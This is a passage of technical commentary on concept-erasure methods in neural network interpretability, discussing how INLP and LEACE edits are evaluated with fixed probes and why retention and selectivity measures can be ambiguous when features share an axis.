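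Canby and colleagues did not retrain their validation probes after the edit, so INLP's low completeness does not show how much a new probe could recover. They point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the probes were never trained on activations like the edited ones, and their outputs on them may be arbitrary. Keeping the probes fixed makes some sense for a running network, because its later layers aren't retrained either, but it doesn't make sense for a retention test.

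Retention is also ambiguous. When an edit makes another property harder to read, Canby and colleagues count this as poor selectivity, whereas in a nullspace test the same loss counts as evidence that the two properties are connected. In some networks studied by Samanta and colleagues, two independent features pointed in opposite directions along one axis. Erasing one with LEACE roughly doubled the error in reconstructing the other, from 0.020 to 0.044, because the features shared an axis, not because the network computed one from the other.
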